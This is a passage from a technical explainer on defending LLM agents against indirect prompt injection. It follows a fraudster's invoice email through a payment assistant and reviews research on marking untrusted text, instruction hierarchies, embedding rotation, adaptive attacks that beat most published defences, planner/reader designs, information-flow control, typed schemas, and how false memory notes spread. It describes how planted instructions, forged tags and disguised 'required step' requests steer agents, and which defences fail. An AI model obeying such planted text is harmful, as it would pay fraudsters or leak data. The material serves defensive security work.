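The payment assistant has to read invoices on the day they arrive, so nobody checks their text first. Suppose a fraudster sends an email that looks like Northgate's March invoice. It includes a sentence asking whatever software reads it to send the £4,200 to an account ending in 9038.

When a clerk asks for the payment, the mailbox search returns this email and the software adds it to the context, tagged as tool output. If the fraudster's sentence influences the model enough, the model generates a call to the payment tool with the account ending in 9038. Because the call is well-formed and comes from its own model, the software creates the draft.

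Developers can change how the email looks in the context, train the model to respond to it differently, or alter how the model represents it internally. With all three methods, whether the agent follows instructions in the email still depends on the model. Developers can also keep the email away from the model that chooses tool calls, and have ordinary software check each call before it runs.

### Marking the text

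*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways of marking outside text. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so "invoice for March" becomes "invoice^for^March". Encoding rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which looks like random letters but is readable to capable models. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. These methods don't change the model itself, so a company can use them with a model it rents from a vendor.

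The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each containing a variation on one simple attack, a command to forget earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. They tested OpenAI models from 2023 and earlier. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, it followed the command 50 to 60 per cent of the time. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo became much worse at ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text first, while GPT-4 handled most of them.

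Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can insert them too. Datamarking is harder to imitate because the software can remove any copies of the marking character from an email before adding its own.

Google tried a similar method on emails, inserting a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's wording, and would probably work poorly in some languages. The markers may therefore have made a hostile command harder for the model to recognise without helping it identify where the command came from.

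### Training the model to rank its sources

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything in a tool result. To teach it to follow lower-level instructions that fit the operator's purpose, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to answer as it would have answered the whole request. When an instruction conflicted with one from a higher level, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction.

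Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting with the model's higher-priority instructions. They trained a second model to insert instructions into search results to confuse the first, and trained the first to give the same answer as it had without them. They trained only on search results, but the model also became more resistant to instructions in the results of other tools. Robustness improved by up to 63 per cent across the main tests and by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also refused more harmless requests in two tests where those requests were designed to resemble attacks. The researchers thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

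*StruQ* (2024) separates instructions from data more strictly. A program in front of the model puts the two in different parts of a fixed format, and developers fine-tune the model to follow only the instruction part. *SecAlign* (2024) also trains the model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely relative to one that follows a request planted in the data. For example, if the instruction is to state an invoice's total and the invoice contains an added request to write a poem, the preferred response is "£4,200" and the rejected one is the poem. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, this cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8 per cent. The tests covered three attacks with fixed wording and three that used automated optimisation.

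*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapts the method for agents. It varies where the added request appears and uses the model's own answers as training examples, to change the model as little as possible in other ways. The trained model runs as fast as before.

All of this training depends on the software labelling each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a trained model gives more influence to any text that carries a privileged tag, and cites attacks that forge such tags inside tool output. A supplier's name that the software inserts into the prompt template gets the same extra influence without any forgery. The payment assistant might also need five levels to rank the template, the clerk, policy documents, memory notes and suppliers' emails. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026),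 no earlier published method trained more than three or four.

### Changing how the model represents data

A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. The word "pay" has the same embedding whether the clerk or the fraudster typed it, so the model must infer its role from the surrounding text. Ye and colleagues showed that the model often relies on the text's style and ignores the tag.

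Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each token two possible embeddings. A token in an instruction keeps its usual one. For a token in data, the software takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

If a pair is (3, 4), the rotated pair is (−4, 3). Its length is still 5, but its dot product with the original is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so their cosine similarity is also 0. When a word comes from an email, its vector is therefore perpendicular to the word's usual vector. Nothing the fraudster writes can undo the rotation, because the software applies it according to where the text came from.

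The researchers tested six open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained each on about 52,000 ordinary, attack-free examples and compared it with the same model trained to use tags alone. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions, where the model should obey it, or in the data, where it should not. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. The table gives average success rates for indirect prompt injection. Each test used prepared attacks and a single exchange with the model.

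| Test | Tags alone | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

The rotation seems to cause the improvement, because when the researchers gave the injected text ordinary instruction embeddings, the model obeyed it almost twice as often. But about a third of the attacks in the StruQ tests still worked. On the out-of-distribution test, ASIDE did slightly worse than tags with one of the six models. Zverev and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work, so the method remains untested on the long loops agents run in. The payment company could use it only with a model that it can fine-tune and whose code it can change.

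### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence can do well against prepared attacks and still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

Their automated attacks run in a loop in which a program proposes an injection, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts. In the reinforcement learning version, the attacking model's weights are updated. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the systems by hand. They assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, however much computation it took. The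 rates below therefore describe repeated attempts with feedback, and are a poor guide to the chance that a single email succeeds.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Search | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
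| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate classifier | Search | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

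The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from extracting harmful content, and also failed. The rates come from different tests, so we cannot use them to rank the defences. Comparison with prepared attacks is more informative: on the AgentDojo tasks, these succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and 2 per cent against Meta-SecAlign.

Many successful injections did not look like attacks. Some presented the attacker's task as a step required by the user's request, so repeating the request did not help. A fraudster could write, for example, that the bank will reject Northgate's payment until someone registers a new account. Detectors had trouble with such text because it resembles ordinary business correspondence, and a stricter setting would have blocked more genuine messages.

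On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, but this measure counts a scenario as a success if even one participant succeeded.

Some of these conditions favoured the attacker. For example, the search against the detectors used their confidence scores after each attempt, and a stranger emailing the accounts office would never see those scores. He could still practise on his own copies if the company used a public detector and a widely available model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks but shouldn't be the only protection.

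### Newer models and repeated attempts

Nasr and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, but more recent research shows the same gap between simple and tailored attacks. Ye and colleagues' plain commands rarely worked, whereas Zhang and colleagues' tailored emails usually got GPT-5.4 to save a false note in a single attempt. Neither study measured how often an agent could be made to pay a stranger. That rate could well be lower, because paying a stranger is more conspicuous than saving a note.

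Newer models may also resist injected instructions by asking for clarification before they act. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 did this consistently in the paper's experiments. AgentDojo is designed for agents that act at once, so the questions interrupted the test. Asking would help the payment company if the clerk understood the question. If the assistant asked only whether it should complete the bank registration for Northgate, she might say yes.

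A published success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding, a fraudster who sends ten emails has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who sends 100 has about a 63 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent. The same email sent 100 times may fail for the same reason each time, whereas an attacker who learns from his failures can do better than these figures. When a vendor quotes an injection success rate, the company should ask how many attempts each attacker had and whether he could adapt to the defence.

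### A planner that never reads the email

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker can fool the model. It therefore requires that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees. The table applies them to the payment assistant.

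| Design | How the assistant would work | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing to the model, but the assistant cannot read invoices |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads the email | Change the values in those calls, such as the account number |
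| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each invoice and returns only a restricted answer, such as a number | Falsify the answer for its own invoice |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the email, and the planning model passes on its answer without seeing it | Falsify the answer |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program that calls the tools and a reading model | Falsify values that the program takes from the email |
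| Context minimisation | The software deletes the clerk's message once it has turned it into a search | Anything it could do before, since this design covers injections in the user's message |

The last design could still help with the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, because those put a stranger's text in the user's message.

Fixing the plan first is not enough. If the plan is to read the invoice and pay the account listed on it, the fraudster can put their own account number on the invoice without changing the plan. The company has to get the account number from a source other than the invoice.

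Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses the program-writing design. SC Media describes its main protection as a policy engine outside the model that uses fixed rules to decide whether each action may run. Microsoft's FIDES combines a planner, a reader without tools and a policy check. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how FIDES labels every piece of data and uses the labels to decide what the agent may do.

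One label records integrity, which means whether an untrusted person could have influenced the data. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The other label records confidentiality, as a list of people who may read the data. If one file is open to the clerk, the finance director and the auditor, and another to the director, the auditor and a warehouse manager, only the director and the auditor may read a text derived from both:

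{clerk, director, auditor} ∩ {director, auditor, manager} = {director, auditor}

Before each tool call, the software checks two rules. The agent may take an action with real consequences, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. It may send information only if every recipient is on that information's list of permitted readers. The software checks the labels, not the email's wording, so rephrasing the request doesn't help the fraudster.

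### The email's path through the system

Suppose the payment company builds its assistant this way. The clerk asks it to pay Northgate's March invoice. The planning model has received only the company's template and her request, both trusted, and it calls the mailbox search.

The search returns the fraudster's email. The software labels the body untrusted, stores it under the name EMAIL_1 and shows the planner only that name. To get the invoice total, the planner calls the reading model to extract it from EMAIL_1. The reading model processes the whole email, including the sentence about the account ending in 9038, and may follow that sentence. But it has no tools, so it can only return text, which the software stores as TOTAL_1 and also labels untrusted.

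The planner takes the account number from the supplier register, which only accounts staff can edit, and calls the payment tool. At that point it is working with these values.

| Value | Source | Integrity label | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to pay Northgate | Clerk | Trusted | The full request |
| EMAIL_1 | Mailbox | Untrusted | The name only |
| TOTAL_1 | Reader, from EMAIL_1 | Untrusted | The name only |
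| Account ending in 4417 | Supplier register | Trusted | The full number |

The company's policy for the payment tool requires the decision to pay and the account number to be trusted, but lets the total come from an email because the clerk checks it before releasing the money. The call meets the policy, so the software replaces TOTAL_1 with its value and creates a draft payment to Northgate's real account. FIDES allows the same kind of distinction for messages, where the recipient must be trusted but the text need not be.

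If the planner had instead tried to pay an account whose number the reader took from the email, the software would have refused the call because the number was untrusted. It would also have refused the call if the planner itself had opened EMAIL_1, because everything the planner decided afterwards would count as untrusted.

The fraudster can still make the reader report a total of £42,000. He can also tamper with any text that the assistant drafts from his email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a reader drafting a reply could copy confidential data from its input into the reply as invisible characters, or include a new injection aimed at the colleague who receives it. The confidentiality rule should stop the leak if the software has labelled the data correctly, but the new injection would reach anyone allowed to read the reply.

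Costa and colleagues' default setup for FIDES also treats the agent's answer to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. The EchoLeak attack sent out data through an image address in Copilot's answer, so a company whose software loads images automatically would need to turn on FIDES's option to check answers as well.

A simpler option is to remove dangerous tools once the agent has read anything untrusted, which *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) calls a fence. The payment assistant would lose its payment tool as soon as it opened a supplier's email, and the clerk would start a new session to make the payment. The paper also examines a list of approved payees, using a banking task in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. The list blocks payments to any account not on it, but an injection can still make the agent pay an approved supplier twice.

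### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. For the security test, they paired each task with every attack goal for the same setting. The attack used prepared wording that named the agent's tools and did not adapt to the defence. They averaged the results over five runs.

With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent without policy checks carried out 152 injections, excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and FIDES without policy checks carried out 21. With the checks on, neither agent carried out any. The checks therefore provided the guarantee, and the separate reader mainly let the agent finish more of its work with the checks on.

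The next table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Full protection therefore lowered GPT-4o's task completion rate by about 34 percentage points, even with FIDES. Some of that loss occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of stored values or opened data it did not need. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks under FIDES, compared with GPT-4o's 41 per cent. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

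The figure of zero successful attacks also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers knew in advance where the attacks would come from. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to decide for itself which fields to distrust. If it trusted email subject lines and checked only the bodies, an attacker could put an instruction in the subject line. The figure also excludes attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything.

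*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that someone must also write the policy's rules for each task. This is manageable for an assistant that drafts payments, but much less so for a general assistant that might do anything its user asks.

### When an agent has to act on what it reads

An invoice is a request to pay, so an assistant that never acted on requests in emails could not pay the invoices it receives there. *Learning to Inject* raises this objection to systems like CaMeL, arguing that agents lose the flexibility that makes them useful when they must fix their actions before reading anything. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model that never followed lower-level instructions would be much less capable, although their own version ignored all instructions in tool results.

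Costa and colleagues' results partly support the objection. In 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on what the agent read. Many banking tasks required the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. The share was only 5 per cent for office work and 10 per cent for travel.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the loss of flexibility. They doubt that general-purpose agents can be made reliably safe with current models, and suggest building agents for narrower jobs. In their study of an email and calendar assistant, they think it very unlikely that outside text should determine which actions the assistant takes or in what order. Similarly, for the payment assistant, the email supplies facts such as the total, while the clerk's request and company policy determine the steps.

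When the steps do depend on the email, the reader can answer a narrow question, and the planner can use the answer to choose among actions the company has already approved. In Costa and colleagues' example, the reader reports only whether an email contains a meeting request. If it does, the planner creates a calendar event without reading the details. A hostile email can make the agent schedule an unwanted meeting, but it can't make the agent do anything else. The FIDES tests did not use these restricted answers, so some failed tasks might succeed with them.

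*Twin Agent* (2026) gives the agent that reads tool output more freedom. This agent explores the results and sends short hints to a second agent, which can act but sees only trusted text and the hints. The paper calls this secure by design, on the assumption that short injections rarely work against leading models. That assumption looks risky for payments, because "Northgate's account now ends in 9038" is short, contains no command and could be a faithful report of what the first agent read. An injection detector also screens each hint, but Nasr and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on it.

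The remaining option is to ask a person. When the policy blocks an action, the software can show the clerk the action and the email that prompted it. Policy checks can keep these requests rare enough for her to read, since her approval is needed only when untrusted text would affect something important.

### Use in commercial products

In August 2026, an SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos reported that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM design, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Most of these are coding tools, and the article doesn't say how this was checked, so a specialised product for email or payments could be an exception. The author recommends controls that companies can add around existing agents, such as sandboxes and separate password storage, which is the kind of work security companies do.

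The article also cites the Agents Rule of Two, a rule of thumb that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. The payment assistant does all three. The article reports that a Google study of public web pages found 32 per cent more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025, though the number in November is unknown.

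The payment company can build much of this protection without waiting for a vendor, because its assistant follows nearly the same steps for every invoice. A developer can write those steps once as an ordinary program that finds the email, uses a model without tools to extract the total, takes the account number from the supplier register and creates the draft. No model then chooses the tool calls, so the fraudster's sentence cannot change which tools are called. The clerk could no longer make unusual requests in her own words, and someone would have to handle those by hand.

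## What do typed schemas block, and what still gets through?

Even if the payment company writes the assistant's steps as a fixed program, a model still reads each supplier's email and supplies values to the payment tool. A typed schema limits those values by giving each field in a message a type, such as a whole number, a date or a choice from a list. Ordinary software checks every message against the schema. The check covers only form, so a numeric amount within the permitted range passes even if it doesn't match the invoice.

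### Two ways to enforce a schema

In validation after generation, a program checks the model's message once it is complete. If a field is missing, has the wrong type or holds a value outside its limits, the program rejects the message and either prompts the model again or sends the invoice to a person.

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid message. Each time the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the software sets the probability of any token that could not continue a valid message to zero. Suppose the model has reached the supplier field and gives a probability of 0.6 to a word from a fraudster's email, 0.3 to Northgate's ID and 0.1 to Harlow Print's. The software removes the word and rescales the two IDs to 0.75 and 0.25, so the model has to write one of them. Costa and colleagues use this method in FIDES, where the planner attaches a schema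 to each question it sends to the reading model, so the answer always has a known type.

A company that uses constrained decoding should still validate. Decoding constraints apply only to text that its own model generates, not to data from an outside server. They are poorly suited to rules that connect two fields, such as a due date that must fall after the invoice date. They can also hide a warning sign. When validation rejects a message, the company learns that something about the email was odd, whereas constrained decoding turns the same problem into a valid supplier ID.

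### Checking arguments and results

A schema for a tool's arguments checks what the model sends, regardless of why the model sent it. The safest schema omits the dangerous field. If the payment tool accepts only a supplier ID and the software looks up the account number in the supplier register, the model has no field in which to enter the fraudster's account ending in 9038.

A schema for a tool's results checks them before the model reads them. This works well for a tool that compares bank details and can answer only "match" or "no match". It does little for a mailbox search, because emails are free text and the schema could require only that the result be text. To get typed data out of an email, the company needs a separate model without tools to read it, as in the planner and reader designs, and has to apply the schema to that model's answer.

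### An invoice schema

The reading model might return these four fields for each invoice.

| Field | Rule | False content that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier ID | One of the 40 IDs in the supplier register | Another approved supplier |
| Amount | £0.01 to £5,000.00, in whole pence | £4,900 instead of £4,200 |
| Invoice date | A day within the past 365 | A date that makes the invoice look overdue |
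| Note | Up to 200 letters, digits, spaces and full stops | Almost any short sentence |

Suppose the fraudster's email tells the reading model to have the money sent to the account ending in 9038, and the model obeys. It can put this request in the note, but not in the amount, the date or the supplier field, which accepts only the 40 IDs. If the planning model reads the note, the fraudster's instruction has got past the schema, so the software should show the note only to the clerk.

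Without the note, an attacker can still make the reading model return £4,900 for a £4,200 invoice, or Harlow Print's ID instead of Northgate's. Both values pass every check in the schema. A dishonest supplier would gain £700 from the false amount, though an outsider gains nothing if the company pays Harlow by mistake.

### How much a field can carry

The number of possible values determines how much information a field can hold:

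capacity in bits = log₂(number of possible values)

A choice among eight expense categories holds log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The note's alphabet has 64 characters (52 upper- and lower-case letters, ten digits, the space and the full stop), so each character holds 6 bits and 200 characters hold 1,200 bits. The supplier ID holds about 5.3 bits, the amount 18.9 and the date 8.5. Together these three fields hold about 33 bits, enough to encode five characters of text but not a sentence.

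Costa and colleagues build this idea into FIDES's labels. They rank types by capacity, from yes/no values to choices from a list to free text. A policy can then refuse untrusted free text but let an untrusted yes/no answer influence a consequential action, because the yes/no answer carries only one bit.

But a single bit can do great damage if an important decision depends on it. Suppose the schema had a yes/no field for whether staff had confirmed new bank details by phone, and the reading model filled it in from the email. A "yes" would be enough to get a fraudster past the company's main safeguard. The company should therefore consider what would happen if an attacker chose the value of each field, and use a source the attacker can't write to for any field that can waive a check.

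Numbers also need limits. A 1,000-digit whole number holds about 3,300 bits, more than the note, and a long enough list of small numbers can hold as much. A model is unlikely to mistake a number for a command, but GPT-4 could read text encoded in base64, so a capable model might decode a long list of numbers as letters. Capping both the value and the list length prevents this.

### Tests of typed results

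*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) splits an agent into one that reads untrusted content and one that acts. The reading agent can pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list. Free text can travel only as a stored value that the acting agent never sees.

They built three agents this way. In an online shop, the reading agent turned each product review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The acting agent saw the medians and the number of reviews. For a meeting scheduler, the reading agent returned a list of time slots from the other person's emails. For a programming agent, the reading agent turned a bug report into a file number and the lines that needed fixing.

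| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meeting scheduler | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The zero attack success rates follow from the design, because the attacker's words never reach the acting agent, however well chosen they are. Without that protection, testing each agent against a single prepared attack would be weak evidence. The loss in performance depended on the task. A scheduler needs only a time slot, but a programmer's description of a bug explains much more than its location, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the fall in bug fixing to the loss of that description.

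They also state that types do not stop false information. In their example, someone could mislead a trading agent that reads social media by posting many negative comments about a company. The shopping agent has some protection because a few extreme reviews have little effect on a median, but this fails if the attacker writes most of the reviews.

Two evaluations from 2026 used looser formats. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested JSON formatting and the use of separate agents, both individually and together. They sent 22,899 prepared attacks to an email agent running GPT-5-mini and kept the 649 that worked. When the same agent had to summarise each email in JSON, a text format that labels each value with a field name, 92 of the 649 attacks (14.18 per cent) still worked. When one agent read email and another sent it, without JSON, two attacks worked. None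 worked when the two measures were combined.

That zero is weaker evidence than the zeros in the table. Cheng and Tsao's format included a free-text summary of the email, and injected content got into 63.7 per cent of the summaries. The acting agent received this text and happened not to obey it. Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks designed to survive the summary, or report how well the agents did their ordinary work.

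In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), the model stated what data it expected when it called a tool, in what format and within what limits, and then extracted only that data from the result. For long text, a second step showed the text to the model and, if the model responded with a tool call, removed the words that had triggered it. The table gives AgentDojo results for both steps together, against the strongest of three prepared attacks.

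| Model | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | Tasks completed without attack, defended | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

With extraction alone, gpt-oss-120b completed 54.6 per cent of the tasks and the attack succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time. In this method, a model chooses and applies the format, so a hostile result could influence the extraction. A fixed schema that a program enforces doesn't have this weakness. The second step was especially harmful for Qwen3-32B, which often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted information that the task needed.

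### What the Model Context Protocol requires

A company that gets its tools from outside servers through MCP depends partly on the protocol's rules. In the version of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to publish an output schema for each tool and requires the tool's structured results to conform to any schema published. It recommends, but does not require, that the client, on the agent's side, validate those results. The June 2025 version had the same rule on output schemas (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Servers must also validate all the arguments they receive. A hostile server can ignore both requirements, and a client can comply with the rule on output schemas without checking anything.

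Even a client that validates structured results can let unchecked text through. To support older clients, the specification recommends that a server also send each structured result as plain text. This text should contain the same data, but in one of the specification's examples it is a sentence saying that the tool found two users. The schema covers only the structured copy, so validating that copy does not help if the client then gives the model the plain text. The payment company's software should discard the server's text and write its own from the validated fields.

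JSON Schema, the language used for Model Context Protocol (MCP) schemas, also accepts fields that the schema doesn't mention by default, and the sample output schemas in the MCP specification leave this default in place. A server could therefore add a field whose value, or even whose name, is an instruction to the model. The company can forbid unlisted fields with a single setting. It should also test that its client enforces the limits the company relies on, because older clients may fail to validate input schemas that use newer features, according to an MCP compatibility note.

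### Errors, guesses and changed schemas

Text can also reach the model through error messages. MCP recommends that clients pass a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct its call, such as a message explaining that a departure date must be in the future. The server writes these messages as free text, so a hostile server could report a failure and put its instruction in the explanation. The payment company can replace each error with one of a few fixed codes, such as "not found" or "invalid date", and keep the original wording in a log for developers.

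The company's own validator can cause the same problem, because many validators quote the value they reject. If the reading model puts the fraudster's sentence in the date field, the validator may quote that sentence in its error message, and the software may then pass the message to the planning model. The error message should name the field and leave out its content.

Required fields can make a model guess. If an invoice has no date and the schema requires one, constrained decoding forces the model to write a date. If a new company called Northgate Paper sends an invoice, the model can only choose among the 40 approved suppliers and may well pick Northgate Packaging. Both errors look like correct answers. Adding "not stated" to the date field and "none of these" to the supplier list gives the model a truthful option, and the software can send invoices with either value to a clerk.

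A tool's provider can also change the schema. If it turns a field with two permitted answers into free text, a result containing an instruction would pass validation. Pinning the tool's definition catches this change if the hash includes the output schema. Or the company can write its own schema for the fields it uses and check every result against that instead of the provider's.

### When the task needs prose

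A clerk might ask the assistant to summarise a long dispute with a supplier. The answer can't be limited to a list of permitted values, and a free-text summary can contain a malicious instruction. The company can let a model without tools write the summary and show it to the clerk, as long as the software never places the summary in the context of a model that can draft payments. The clerk has to treat the summary as if the supplier had written it, since a hostile email can make it misleading.

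Sometimes the acting model itself needs an explanation, as in bug fixing. *Twin Agent*, which shares three authors with the paper on the typed bug-fixing agent, argues that a fixed set of types is hard to design when useful and irrelevant material are mixed together. It replaces the types with short text hints and lets developers adjust the maximum length. The software cuts off or blocks any hint that is too long. The paper reports that performance stayed high on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks. However, the fraudster's request would still fit in a short hint, as it does in the invoice schema's note.

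### Checking whether a valid value is true

Yu and colleagues describe a case that their method doesn't stop. A user asks an agent to pay Doctor John, and the agent looks up his email address. The lookup returns the attacker's address in the correct format, so the agent calls the right tool but names the attacker as the recipient. Yu and colleagues know of no comprehensive benchmark for attacks of this kind. The low attack rates in their table mostly concern unauthorised tool calls, so they provide little evidence about false values.

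The payment company can catch many false values by comparing them with a second source. Its own purchase order records what staff agreed to buy and at what price. If the order is for £4,200 and the reading model returns £4,900, the software holds the payment. The comparison also catches a wrong supplier, because the order lists Northgate as the supplier. The second source has to be one the invoice's sender can't change. A PDF attached to the same email would contain the same false amount, as would a memory note the assistant saved from an earlier email by the same fraudster.

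Some bills, such as electricity bills, have no purchase order. The software can compare them with previous bills and hold any that are, for example, 20 per cent above the average for the past year. A supplier who raised prices slightly each month could stay under that threshold for a long time, so someone should also compare the yearly totals.

Limits on single payments need to be combined with limits on totals. A schema with a maximum of £5,000 per payment accepts five payments of £4,900, which add up to £24,500. If the software also refuses to pay more against an order than the order's value, it stops both these repeated payments and duplicate invoices.

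Strict limits block some legitimate payments. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of permitted payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models from 2026. When there was no attack, the list reduced the share of tasks completed from 100 to 80 per cent on both models, because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The attack had already failed against at least one of the models without the list, so there the list reduced task completion without measurably reducing successful attacks. The test had only 20 cases per condition and one kind of attack, too few to show that a company could do without such a list.

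A person can decide the cases the software holds. The MCP specification recommends that someone always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. For a held payment, the clerk should also see the amount on the purchase order. Before adding a new supplier to the list, she should call the supplier on a number from the company register or another independent source.

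## How does a compromise spread between components, and how is it contained?

The rollback described earlier removed a fraudster's telephone number from the payment assistant's memory, which is enough only if the number had not already spread elsewhere. An assistant also writes reports from its notes, and a company may train the next model on the assistant's logs, so a false note can reach other components before anyone notices it.

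### From an email to the training data

In that incident, a clerk approved the phone number ending in 7781 from the fraudster's email of 3 March. She later called that number to check his new bank details and changed the supplier register, so the company paid him on 24 March. The real Northgate complained on 31 March.

Suppose the number had spread further by then. On 26 March the assistant used its memory to write a quarterly report on suppliers and saved the report in the shared folder that feeds the retrieval store. On 29 March a weekly job selected the payment session's log for the next round of fine-tuning because a clerk had approved the draft.

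| Link | Control that could break it | What the control would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Email to memory, 3 March | Quarantine of conflicting notes | Whether Northgate had really changed its number |
| Memory to register and payment, 24 March | Phone call before any change of bank details | A number for Northgate that did not come from memory |
| Memory to retrieval store, 26 March | Quarantine of new documents | That a number in the report came from a stranger's email |
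| Session log to training data, 29 March | Waiting period and filter | Which notes the session loaded, and that one was false |

The document check passed the report because the file came from the assistant's own login, which is allowed to save reports in that folder. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. Nobody had authorised the assistant to issue supplier contact details. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, the Cisco researcher Idan Habler uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted data with trusted data until the untrusted data passes as normal. In this case, a stranger's claim became an approved note and then a line in a company report.

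The training filter checked the account in the draft against the supplier register. The two matched because the clerk had already changed the register. A 60-day wait would have kept the log out of the training data, since Northgate complained after a week.

Controls at the later links therefore need a record of each item's sources as well as its author. A digital signature on the report would correctly identify the assistant as the author but reveal nothing about the fraudster. *MemLineage* (2026) signs each memory entry and keeps a graph of the earlier entries from which the model derived it. An algorithm estimates how much each earlier entry contributed. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that recovery needs a single graph covering evidence, tools, memory, state changes and actions. For example, the payment company's memory log lists the summary and the task record that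 repeat 7781, but not the report.

### The response, in order

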